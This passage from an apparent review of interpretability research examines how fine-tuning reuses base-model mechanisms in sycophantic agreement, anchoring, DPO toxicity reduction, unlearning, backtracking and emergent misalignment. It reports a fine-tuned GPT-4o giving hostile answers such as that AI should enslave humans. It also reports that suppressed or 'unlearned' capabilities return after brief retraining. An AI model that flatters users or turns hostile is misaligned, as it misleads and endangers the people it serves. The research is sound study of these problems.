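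Adding one fixed pattern of activity to a single layer of the base model had an equally strong effect. The base model then chose the cued option 87 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the model trained by imitation. The comparison is rough because, without a cue, the altered base model answered only 40 percent of the questions correctly, while the model trained by imitation answered 79 percent correctly.

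The most likely explanation is that the 200 examples made the model treat a chat as a place for answering questions, and the heads that follow cues in plain text became active there too, so the model didn't need to be trained to agree.

### What the last stage of training changes

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 are useful for studying fine-tuning because their developers published copies of the models from several training stages. The second-to-last stage trains the model on preference data, and the last uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can check. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option it pointed to. This susceptibility increased over the last stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant. It didn't change in the 70-billion-weight Tulu-3, but reinforcement learning had changed that model's weights only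 1/45 as much as it changed those of the eight-billion-weight version.

The researchers then swapped attention patterns between the copies from before and after reinforcement learning, in the six layers just below the lowest head that looks at the cued option. With $s$ for susceptibility, they measured the effect as

$$M = \frac{s_{\text{swapped}} - s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{donor}} - s_{\text{own}}} ,$$

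so that 1 means a copy has become as susceptible as the one that donated the patterns. For suggestions from the user, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both model families and in both directions.

In the first round of controls in Tulu-3, some randomly chosen sets of layers moved susceptibility just as much. The researchers noticed only afterwards that those sets included the layer with the circuit's most important output head. In a second round, they excluded that layer in advance and tested 20 new random sets in each family. Each set moved susceptibility by less than 0.3 of the difference.

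Strengthening the cue-reading heads' attention in Tulu-3 did not reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning seems to act mainly through the layers that feed those heads. This is a form of gating, since earlier layers determine how strongly the cue affects an existing circuit. But the experiment doesn't show which weights reinforcement learning changed, because the donated attention patterns also reflect the computation in all the layers below the swap.

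The developers' choices in fine-tuning also affect how strongly a cue changes the answer, although the base model determines which heads respond to it. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama has the same base as Tulu-3, but cues raised the probability of the wrong option by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's model than in Tulu-3. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. When models wrote free-form answers, the circuit played only a modest role.

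### Stated opinions

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning amplifies some parts of the circuit behind sycophantic agreement and not others. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, "opinion heads" in the earlier layers detect the user's stated answer. "Answer retrieval heads" in later layers then retrieve an answer, whether or not anyone has expressed an opinion.

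The base and tuned models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads (Jaccard scores of 0.54 and 0.82). The retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in both models (0.117 and 0.118). The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

Selecting heads because they are strong after tuning tends to exaggerate their growth. A line fitted to all the early heads had a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase. Even some of this increase may come from the format, because the instruction-tuned model received the questions as a chat and the base model received them as plain text. Gupta's experiments show how much difference the format can make.

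These heads are a clear case of gating because most of them kept their role and became stronger, although their overlap of 0.54 would not count as high under Pandere's rule. The score is low because the list is short and three heads crossed its cutoff.

Which heads matter also depends on the kind of pressure. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Some of the others suppressed the original answer. Gupta's circuit contributed to similar retractions, but resetting its heads reversed only 44 percent of them in Llama, compared with 75 percent in the small Gemma model.

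### Irrelevant numbers

An overlap score can also overstate similarity. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. They put a sentence about a slot machine, containing either a low or a high number, before each of 100 factual questions with numerical answers. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chose among nine options, and the answers of all four models shifted toward the number.

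The researchers compared circuits made up of the top 5 percent of edges. The overlap was 0.47 to 0.49 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and 0.49 to 0.55 between the circuits for low and high numbers in the same model. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than replacing a low number with a high one did.

Owusu and colleagues then tested whether one circuit could do another's work. They ran the model on a prompt without the number, kept the activity of the chosen circuit, and replaced everything else with activity from the prompt that included the number. With $m$ for the score of the correct option minus that of the option matching the number, they calculated

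$$f = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}} ,$$

where "none" means keeping no part of the original activity and "all" means keeping the whole of it. A value near 1 means that the circuit preserves nearly all of the model's original preference for the correct answer.

Within a model, the circuits for low and high numbers could replace each other. Circuits from the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model were often interchangeable for high numbers, but not for low ones. For low numbers, the base Qwen model scored 0.917 with its own circuit but only 0.291 with the circuit from its instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.408 with its own circuit and 0.166 with the base model's. Two circuits can therefore share about two-thirds of their edges and still not be interchangeable, if the remaining third includes connections that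 the behaviour needs.

### How much overlap is a lot?

Comparing a circuit with randomly chosen heads shows only that the overlap isn't due to chance. Comparing it with the circuit for a different task is a stricter test, because a model may need some components for almost everything it does. Li and Subramani (2026) made this comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions.

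Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when they were built from attention heads and whole layers of neurons. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were layers of neurons and three were attention heads, one of which directed most of its attention to a marker at the start of the text.

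The method used to find a circuit made more difference than the task. Two standard methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23. Overlap scores from studies that used different methods are therefore hard to compare, and 0.56 is not the right baseline for Pandere's scores, which count only heads.

A fairer scale would use two baselines from the same model and method. Researchers could find the circuit for an unrelated task, and also find the original circuit a second time from new examples, then calculate

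$$\frac{J_{\text{before, after}} - J_{\text{unrelated}}}{J_{\text{repeat}} - J_{\text{unrelated}}} .$$

A result of 0 would mean that the fine-tuned circuit resembles the old one no more than an unrelated task's circuit does, and 1 would mean that the two differ no more than repeated measurements of the same circuit do. If the two baselines were 0.5 and 0.9, for example, an overlap of 0.60 would give a result of 0.25, and an overlap of 0.82 would give 0.8. Qwen and Gemma would then look very different, although both count as gating under Pandere's rule.

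A component can also recur without being important. In Li and Subramani's Boolean logic task, largely the same components appeared across examples, but disabling them did little more damage than disabling random ones. Disabling a component can also understate its importance, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, because other components that were opposing its signal stop doing so once the signal is gone. Moving activity between models, as Gupta's group did, avoids some of these problems because it tests whether a component carries the difference researchers want to explain.

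### Heads and neurons

Whether a model seems to reuse its circuits depends on how finely researchers divide it into parts. Li and Subramani measured how much of the circuit for a single example consisted of parts that also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples. The median was 88.6 percent when the parts were attention heads and whole layers of neurons, but 3.9 percent when they were individual neurons. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, however. Disabling a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29 points more than disabling another task's neurons.

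The comparisons of base and fine-tuned models described here mostly examine attention heads, whole layers of neurons, and the edges between them. A layer can keep its place in the ranking even when training changes which of its neurons contribute to the task. Brain scans have the same limitation, since a voxel's average response can hide a change among its neurons.

Repeating these studies with neurons wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If few neurons recur from one example to the next in an unchanged model, a low overlap after fine-tuning is only weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit. Researchers would do better to start with a small group of neurons whose function they already know, such as Llama's 28 addition neurons. After fine-tuning the model on questions about months, they could copy those neurons' activity from the base model into the fine-tuned one and test whether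 it still determines the answer.

### Behaviours the base model already had

Most of these studies concern behaviours that fine-tuning only had to adjust. The base models already treated false statements as true, followed misleading cues in plain text, and shifted their estimates toward irrelevant numbers, so it is not surprising that the studies found gating. The old circuits may have limited what fine-tuning could do, or fine-tuning may not have needed new ones.

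Wang's mathematics tasks are a better test, but the base model solved 16 to 40 percent of those problems, so it probably already had some of the machinery. Wang's team also tried two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which the base model solved only 0.9 percent. Standard LoRA fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 60 to 65 percent, depending on the size of the update.

They then combined the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division. Of the combined circuit's 100 strongest edges, 69 were also among the 100 strongest in the circuit for two-step problems. The circuits for the two simpler tasks shared only 51. The model may therefore have built the new skill largely from two older ones. The difference of 18 edges is modest support for this, though, because the combined circuit covers both operations that a two-step problem requires, while each single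 circuit covers only one.

A network trained from random weights would be a useful comparison here too, because the problems themselves may have determined the method. But its heads would have no fixed correspondence to the base model's, so researchers would have to compare the steps of the calculation instead of counting shared heads or edges.

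## Behaviours that fine-tuning suppresses or masks

The toy mechanism with a gate predicts that training against a behaviour will often block a strong mechanism without weakening it much. If so, the machinery behind many behaviours that seem to have disappeared should still work. Similarly, readers may only override their old tolerance for mirrored letters, not lose it. Researchers can check by examining the network's internal activity or measuring how quickly the behaviour returns.

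### Counting letters with a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of a wrapper in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used small networks whose abilities they could specify in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that turns a written program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, with five families of tasks that involved counting or locating letters.

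In the main experiment, a network that could count the letter "a" had to learn to count "b". The researchers planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by making sure that a string had exactly one more "b" than "a". With $n_a$ for the number of "a"s, a network could then get the right answer from

$$\text{answer} = n_a + 1 .$$

Given a string with four "a"s and seven "b"s, a network that used this shortcut would answer 5. It would have learned a wrapper around its old skill instead of learning to count "b"s.

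The outcome depended partly on pretraining. The share of pretraining counting examples that were about "b" was 30 percent in one version and 0.1 percent in another. At 30 percent, the network usually learned to count "b" properly, even when most of the fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut. At 0.1 percent, it did so only if some strings broke the shortcut and the learning rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate. At a hundredth of the pretraining rate, it never learned more than the shortcut.

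The wrappers were small enough that, after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate with poor coverage, disabling 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and damaged the new skill. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activity, could still recover the number of "a"s from most of the fine-tuned networks. Its accuracy fell only when coverage was poor and the learning rate was high. In the compiled networks, attention stayed on "a" unless the researchers used the higher rate and left out the shortcut.

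Finding a count of "a" inside a network that computes $n_a + 1$ doesn't show that unused skills survive, because the network still needs that count. Relearning is a better test. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, networks with good coverage could again count "a" perfectly after 100 to 1,000 steps of retraining, and those with poor coverage after about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count "b" but not "a" in pretraining needed about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Relearning therefore took at least 78 percent fewer steps than this with good coverage but only about 33 percent fewer with poor coverage, so the skill survived better when the network didn't have to distort it to learn the new one.

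### Preference training and toxic text

Jain's networks were artificial. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same kind of survival in GPT-2-medium, a language model that sometimes continues a prompt with insults or obscenities. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, DPO minimises

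$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and during training, $\beta$ sets how strongly the method penalises departures from the original model, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It doesn't depend on how the network achieves this.

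Lee and colleagues first looked for neurons that promote toxic words. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, called its value vector, to the running list of numbers that represents the current token. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe's weights. They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

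Fine-tuning hardly changed the toxic neurons' weights or any others. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 would mean exactly the same direction). But the toxic neurons were less active, because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the signals that reach them.

Many of these small changes came from neurons that were nearly silent. In GPT-2, a silent neuron has a slightly negative activity, so a change in its value vector pushes the signal the opposite way. For example, using made-up numbers, if 1,000 neurons each have an activity of −0.05 and training shifts their value vectors by −0.01 in the same direction, together they add $1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ in that direction. The sum of such small changes can be enough to keep a toxic neuron from responding.

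By the definitions used here, this is closer to suppression than masking, because the toxic neurons respond more weakly. Lee and colleagues describe the capability as bypassed, and they confirmed that the trained model could become toxic again. They suggest that the penalty for departing from the original model spreads out the changes, whereas Jain's fine-tuning had no such penalty and produced local wrappers. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

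In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that toxic neurons account for only a small part of the reduction. They set selected neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four larger groups changed |
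|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24 percent of the reduction in GPT-2 but only about 3 percent in Llama. Lee's group had shown that subtracting a toxic neuron's value vector from the last layer makes the text less toxic. That shows the vector's direction affects toxicity, but not that those neurons normally supply most of the signal.

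The four larger groups include neurons that push away from toxicity and became more active after DPO. Changing all four groups reproduced 85 percent or more of the effect in every model. That result is less impressive because the researchers chose the groups from the roughly half of all neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen, and left out those whose contribution had risen. Still, the correction is convincing on its main point, that DPO makes slight adjustments throughout the network, so the suppression may not depend on a single gate.

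### Suppressed, masked or erased?

A probe may succeed even if fine-tuning has erased the skill, because some of the information may be easy to work out from the input. Researchers therefore can't rule out erasure without comparing the result with a probe of a network that never had the skill.

Suppose a base model can convert Roman numerals, and three versions of it, fine-tuned in different ways, can't. A comparison model, identical except that its pretraining text contained no Roman numerals, needs 2,000 training steps to learn the skill. The numbers in this example are invented.

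| What fine-tuning did | Activity of the old components, relative to the base model | Effect of copying in their activity from the base model | Steps to relearn | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked the skill | 95% | None | 40 | 98% |
| Suppressed the skill | 10% | Correct answers return | 300 | 85% |
| Erased the skill | 0% | Correct answers return | 2,000 | 0% |

Patching, which here means copying activity from the base model, has no effect in the masked model because that model's components already produce nearly the same signal, and something later blocks it. Patching restores the answers in the suppressed model because the copied signal is stronger than the model's own. It also restores them in the erased model, as long as the later layers can still use the copied activity, because that activity already contains the result. Patching can therefore identify masking, but researchers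 need relearning times to tell suppression from erasure.

If the researchers instead compared the models with a network that had random weights, which might need 40,000 steps to learn the skill, they would measure savings of 95 percent even for the erased skill. General damage to a model lowers the savings. A badly damaged model might need 3,000 steps, which would put savings at −50 percent, and the researchers could learn little from that figure about what had happened to Roman numerals in particular.

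Researchers also need to test models in more than one context, because the format alone can hide a behaviour, as it did with the base models that followed misleading cues in plain text but not in chats.

### A language that a speech model lost

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) had a suitable comparison network for measuring savings. They trained speech-recognition models with 109 million weights on one language, then switched abruptly to another, to imitate the experience of children who lose their first language after a family abroad adopts them.

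After 8,400 updates on German, one set of models transcribed about 86 percent of words correctly. The models then trained only on French, and within 4,000 updates their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9 percent, about the same as the 25.4 percent the researchers got by feeding in shuffled signals. In French, the models eventually reached 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for models that had only learned French.

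The models may have retained some knowledge of German even though their German scores collapsed. Each has an encoder, which turns sound into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into text. To test German, the researchers joined the encoder, as it changed during French training, to the decoder from the original German model. The score would fall even if French training had only changed the representation into a form that the old decoder couldn't use.

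When retrained on German, the models reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than models that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French, so learning just any language before French doesn't explain the advantage. The traces of German were mainly in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers, where a probe identified German speech sounds more accurately than it did in the French-only models.

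To find out whether those layers caused the faster relearning, Plantinga's team swapped blocks of layers between the two kinds of model. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers. In their summary, they write that it disappeared, but in the main text they claim only that the swap removed a significant fraction of it. The second claim is safer, though either result would mean that the early layers contribute to the faster relearning.

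Savings of 14 percent are much smaller than the 78 percent or more in Jain's best case. Models trained only on French also learn things about speech that help with German, so the 14 percent counts only what early German adds. Even so, most of the specifically German skill seems to have disappeared. The researchers kept training every weight without lowering the learning rate, and nothing in the French data rewarded the model for retaining German. This partly supports the small-budget explanation, in which old mechanisms survive because fine-tuning is usually brief and gentle. But the trace of German stopped fading after about 15,000 updates on French, which longer training alone doesn't explain.

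Plantinga and colleagues think early layers keep more because later ones depend on them. Changing how the network represents basic sounds would disrupt everything built on those representations, while changing how it represents a word would affect little else. They cite earlier work on image networks that fits this explanation. Training first on blurred pictures left a lasting deficit, but training first on upside-down pictures, which preserve fine detail, did not.

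### Adults adopted as children

The human evidence that Plantinga's team set out to imitate also concerns sounds more than grammar. Pierce and others (2014) studied adoptees who had moved from a Mandarin-speaking to a French-speaking environment. They no longer knew Mandarin, but their brains responded to it more like those of people who had always spoken it than those of people who spoke only French. Choi and others (2017) found that Korean-born adults who had grown up in the Netherlands learned Korean sound distinctions faster than people with no early exposure to Korean.

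An earlier study found that Korean adoptees in Sweden had an advantage with sounds but were worse at judging Korean grammar than Swedish speakers who had not been adopted. A general gift for languages is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage. The results also fit the idea that basic representations last longer than what people build on them, though very young adoptees may not have learned much grammar before adoption.

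Researchers usually attribute such traces to a critical period, when a young brain is especially easy to change. The speech models had no such period, because their learning rate stayed constant after an initial warm-up. Evidently, early experience can leave a lasting trace without a critical period. Age may still matter in people, but we can't tell from the models how much it adds. Plantinga's team trained the models only on sounds and words, so they haven't tested whether grammar fades faster in a network too.

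### Unlearning

Developers sometimes need to remove specific material from a model, such as private information or copyrighted text. Machine unlearning aims to produce the model they would have had without that material, using much less computation than retraining from scratch. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less likely. Another, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the text like a rejected answer in DPO. *ReLearn* (2025) reports that when either method makes a likely word less probable, the lost probability can spread over more or less random words.

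In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearned material comes back. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to process 100 successive removal requests on Yi-6B, a six-billion-weight model, then briefly retrained it on the removed material. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9 percent on the material to be removed and 65.5 percent on the material to be kept.

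| Learning rate for unlearning | Removed material, after unlearning | Removed material, after retraining | Kept material, after unlearning | Kept material, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed to have lost nearly everything, but brief retraining brought almost all of it back. At the highest rate, hardly anything came back because the weights had changed too much, but the model had also lost what it was supposed to keep. Accuracy before retraining was a poor guide to how much would return. A measure of how far the model's internal activity had moved was more useful, averaging 11.5 at the middle rate and 133 at the highest.

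In other runs, Xu's team used a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the removed material fell to 27.8 percent and recovered only to 31.5 percent after retraining on unrelated data. They call this "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is needed because they retrained without any of the removed material, and in their main experiments a tenth of it was enough to restore performance. The removal was also imprecise, since accuracy on the kept material fell by 14 points.

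Retraining on the removed text can also teach it again, so recovery does not by itself show that the knowledge survived. Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if accuracy returns to about its original level, without requiring that the model relearn the text faster than one that had never seen it. Their retrained models scored slightly above the original. The researchers suggest that unlearning followed by relearning might improve a model's representations, but extra training on the same text is a simpler explanation.

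Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for the knowledge without retraining the model itself. They first proved that a model's internal state can contain information that has no effect on its output. The last step of a language model turns its final internal state $r$ into a score for every possible token, $Wr + b$. If moving $r$ in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the tokens' probabilities don't change. For example, if two tokens score 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent, and they stay the same when the scores rise to 7 and 6. A probe can still find information the model represents along that direction, even though it doesn't affect the model's answer.

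The proof shows only that this can happen. To see whether it does, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to write out answers from 80 percent of the removed material and tested it on the other 20 percent. On collections of invented biographies, news articles and hazardous biology, the probes generally recovered more than the models' outputs revealed. After NPO, for example, one model gave the wrong year for a party mentioned in the news, while a probe three layers before the end gave the right one. A single correct year could be a lucky guess, and the overall scores are most informative when researchers compare them with scores from a model that never saw the facts.

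Reisizadeh's team then trained a model to defeat such probes while it was unlearning. The table gives scores for reproducing removed news articles word for word, before and after brief retraining on a small part of the removed material.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | Not applicable |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant | 13.9 | 78.9 |
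| Trained against probes | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Training against probes helped, but it didn't erase the articles. The score of 78.9 is well above the original model's, so the retraining must have taught the model some of the text anew. We can't tell how much of the other recoveries came from memory unless we compare them with a model that learned the same material for the first time.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) avoids that problem by leaving the weights unchanged. The researchers used only English questions to work out how unlearning had shifted a model's internal activity. Correcting for that shift restored some of the knowledge, in other languages as well as English. Random noise was much less effective. The correction is a single general direction and contains no answers, so most of the facts must still have been in the network. The researchers tuned the correction's strength on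 the same questions they used for testing, so their figures are an upper limit on how much they could recover this way.

Removing parts of a model may not permanently erase an ability either. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to recognise names in text, then disabled the half of their neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, the score for recognising names fell from 0.94 to 0.03. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.92.

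Neurons in earlier layers took over much of the function, and many of them had already responded to similar concepts. This resembles a neuronal niche, in which a new function develops where a related one already exists. But in another model, DistilGPT2, disabling the place-name neurons hurt performance less than disabling the same number of neurons at random. Evidently, neurons that respond strongly to a concept are not always the ones the task depends on, so some of the original mechanism may have survived.

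These results are a reason for caution about safety training, because a model that no longer shows a harmful behaviour in tests may still have much of the underlying capability. Jain's group also warns that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper when they later fine-tune a model for an apparently unrelated purpose.

### Leaving material out of pretraining

If fine-tuning rarely erases a skill, developers could try to keep the model from learning it by filtering the pretraining data. Jain and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small scale. They trained models to write simple children's stories with particular features, such as foreshadowing, a bad ending or a plot twist. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing twists, and pretrained a separate model on stories without twists. Then they trained all the models to write twists and counted how many of the generated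 stories had one.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with filtered stories | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned with filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Pretrained without twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before retraining, the model fine-tuned with randomisation was indistinguishable by this measure from the one that had never learned twists. Yet the fine-tuned model passed 50 percent within 30 steps, while the never-trained model had not after 300, so the savings at that threshold were more than 90 percent. Each percentage may come from only 16 stories, since nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth. But the training losses show the same difference, as the never-trained model still hadn't reached the fine-tuned models' loss by the end.

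In this experiment, the effect of leaving the material out lasted at least ten times as long as that of training against it. It wasn't permanent, since both models wrote about the same number of twists after 3,000 steps. The model could learn about characters, expectations and endings from stories without twists, so it probably only had to combine them in a new way to write a twist. The effect of filtering should last longest for material that has little in common with the rest of the pretraining text, such as an isolated fact. Filtering should do less to prevent a skill that a model can assemble from ordinary ones.

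One small model and one feature of children's stories can't show how well filtering works for a large model, or how much a filter can miss before it stops helping. In Jain's counting experiment, a network trained with only 0.1 percent of its counting examples about counting "b" behaved at first as if it had never learned to do it, so an imperfect filter might be enough for some skills. But 0.1 percent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, which could be plenty to learn from.

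## Behaviours that fine-tuning installs

Fine-tuning may have built very little even when the fine-tuned model does something its base model never did in tests. The base model may produce the behaviour once in a hundred attempts, and training then only has to make it common. Or the base model may have the necessary parts but no connection between them, like the toy mechanism whose detector doesn't reach the output. Training has to build the parts only if they are missing, and the recycling hypothesis predicts that this will be slow.

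### Backtracking

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. They often backtrack, abandoning one line of working to try another, typically after a word such as "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines the origin of this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

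The researchers collected 300 samples of the model's reasoning, and another language model marked the places where it backtracked. They then took the activity in layer 10 from about 13 to 8 tokens before each of those places, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and computed

$$v = \bar h_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar h_{\text{all}} ,$$

where $\bar h_{\text{all}}$ is the average activity at comparable positions throughout the text. The result, $v$, is a direction in the network's activity. Adding it to the activity while the model writes is known as steering.

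Ward and colleagues also computed $v$ from the base model by running it on the text the reasoning model had written. The two directions were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74). Steering the reasoning model with the base model's direction made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, and worked about as well as steering it with its own direction. Neither direction had this effect on the base model.

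Backtracking is closer to recycling than sycophancy is, because fine-tuning for sycophancy strengthened the opinion heads without changing their function. The base model already computes the backtracking direction, but the direction causes backtracking only after fine-tuning. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so later layers must turn it into backtracking. It isn't clear what the direction represents in the base model. It might be something like unresolved doubt, which would help to predict how a text continues.

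The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it is often active when the model doesn't backtrack and sometimes inactive when it does. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. The experiment covers only one pair of models. A stronger test would remove the direction from the base model's activity throughout fine-tuning. If backtracking developed just as quickly, that would show the old signal was convenient but not necessary.

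Some base models already backtrack occasionally, and in one of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, reinforcement learning mostly made this existing habit more common. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, counted about 0.3 uses of "Wait" per answer before the training and 5.7 after it.

### A character learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far beyond its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a security class. The model apparently generalised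 from what the examples implied about the assistant's character.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this misalignment to features that formed in pretraining. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to find those that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The most influential one responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned model made such answers rarer. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples removed most of the misalignment.

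By the definition used here, fine-tuning didn't install the hostile persona, because a light intervention produced it in the original model. Fine-tuning changed when the persona is active, much as 200 ordinary assistant answers made models follow misleading cues in chats. The method favours this conclusion, though, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on the base model's activity, so it describes the fine-tuned model using features the base model already had. Training a second autoencoder on the fine-tuned model could reveal any new features.

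### Tasks missing from the training text

A more direct approach is to teach a model a task that it can't have seen. Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, adapted an experiment in which animals watch coloured, moving dots and judge either their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. Lin turned the dots into text with numbers. If $c$ is the strength of the motion, the text gave

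$$\text{left} = \frac{1 - c}{2}, \qquad \text{right} = \frac{1 + c}{2},$$

so that $c = 0.2$ gives 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, and the right answer under a motion cue is "Choose right". Colour worked the same way.

Lin fine-tuned GPT-2 on this task and also trained the same architecture from random weights, which took ten times as many examples to reach the same performance. Disabling attention heads in later layers hurt the fine-tuned network most, and those heads had attention patterns that seemed useful for language in general. The network trained from scratch depended instead on heads in its first layer, which attended to the numbers.

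Pretraining helped less with the decision itself than the tenfold difference suggests, because the untrained network also had to learn what the words and numbers meant. The fine-tuned network had already seen number comparisons in ordinary text, so only the combination of cue and evidence was new. Lin also judged the attention patterns mostly by eye.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled much more tightly which methods a model knew. Its problems use the numbers 0 to 10 under scrambled names, and results wrap around after 10, so 7 + 10 gives 6. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can solve both kinds forward, by following the operations in order (with an unknown $x$ if necessary), or backward, by undoing them from the end. Each method works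 much better on one kind of problem than on the other.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to imitate 2,048 solutions with two to five operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives approximate accuracy for each stage on that stage's problems.

| Methods in the solutions | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
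| Forward only | 80% | 60% |
| Backward only | 80% | 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | 80% | 95% or more |

With reinforcement learning, the model that could already use both methods learned to choose the one that suited each problem. The other two models, which could each use only one method, got better at it but did not learn the other.

This is surprising for the model trained to work backward, because Qwen must have learned to carry out operations in order long before the experiment. Twenty passes of imitation seem to have made that method so rare on these problems that reinforcement learning had no examples of it to reward. Later training therefore depends on what a model still does occasionally, which may be much less than it once learned. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also restricted training with LoRA and a KL penalty. They report that the results held when they varied the training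 settings, but training without either restriction would better test whether new methods can emerge.

### A change in the course of reasoning

The studies so far look for individual signals and methods. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, argue that reasoning training reorganises how a model's activity develops over a whole answer. They split each answer into sentences, recorded the activity at the end of each one, and compressed it into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. They then fitted

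$$z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + \text{noise},$$

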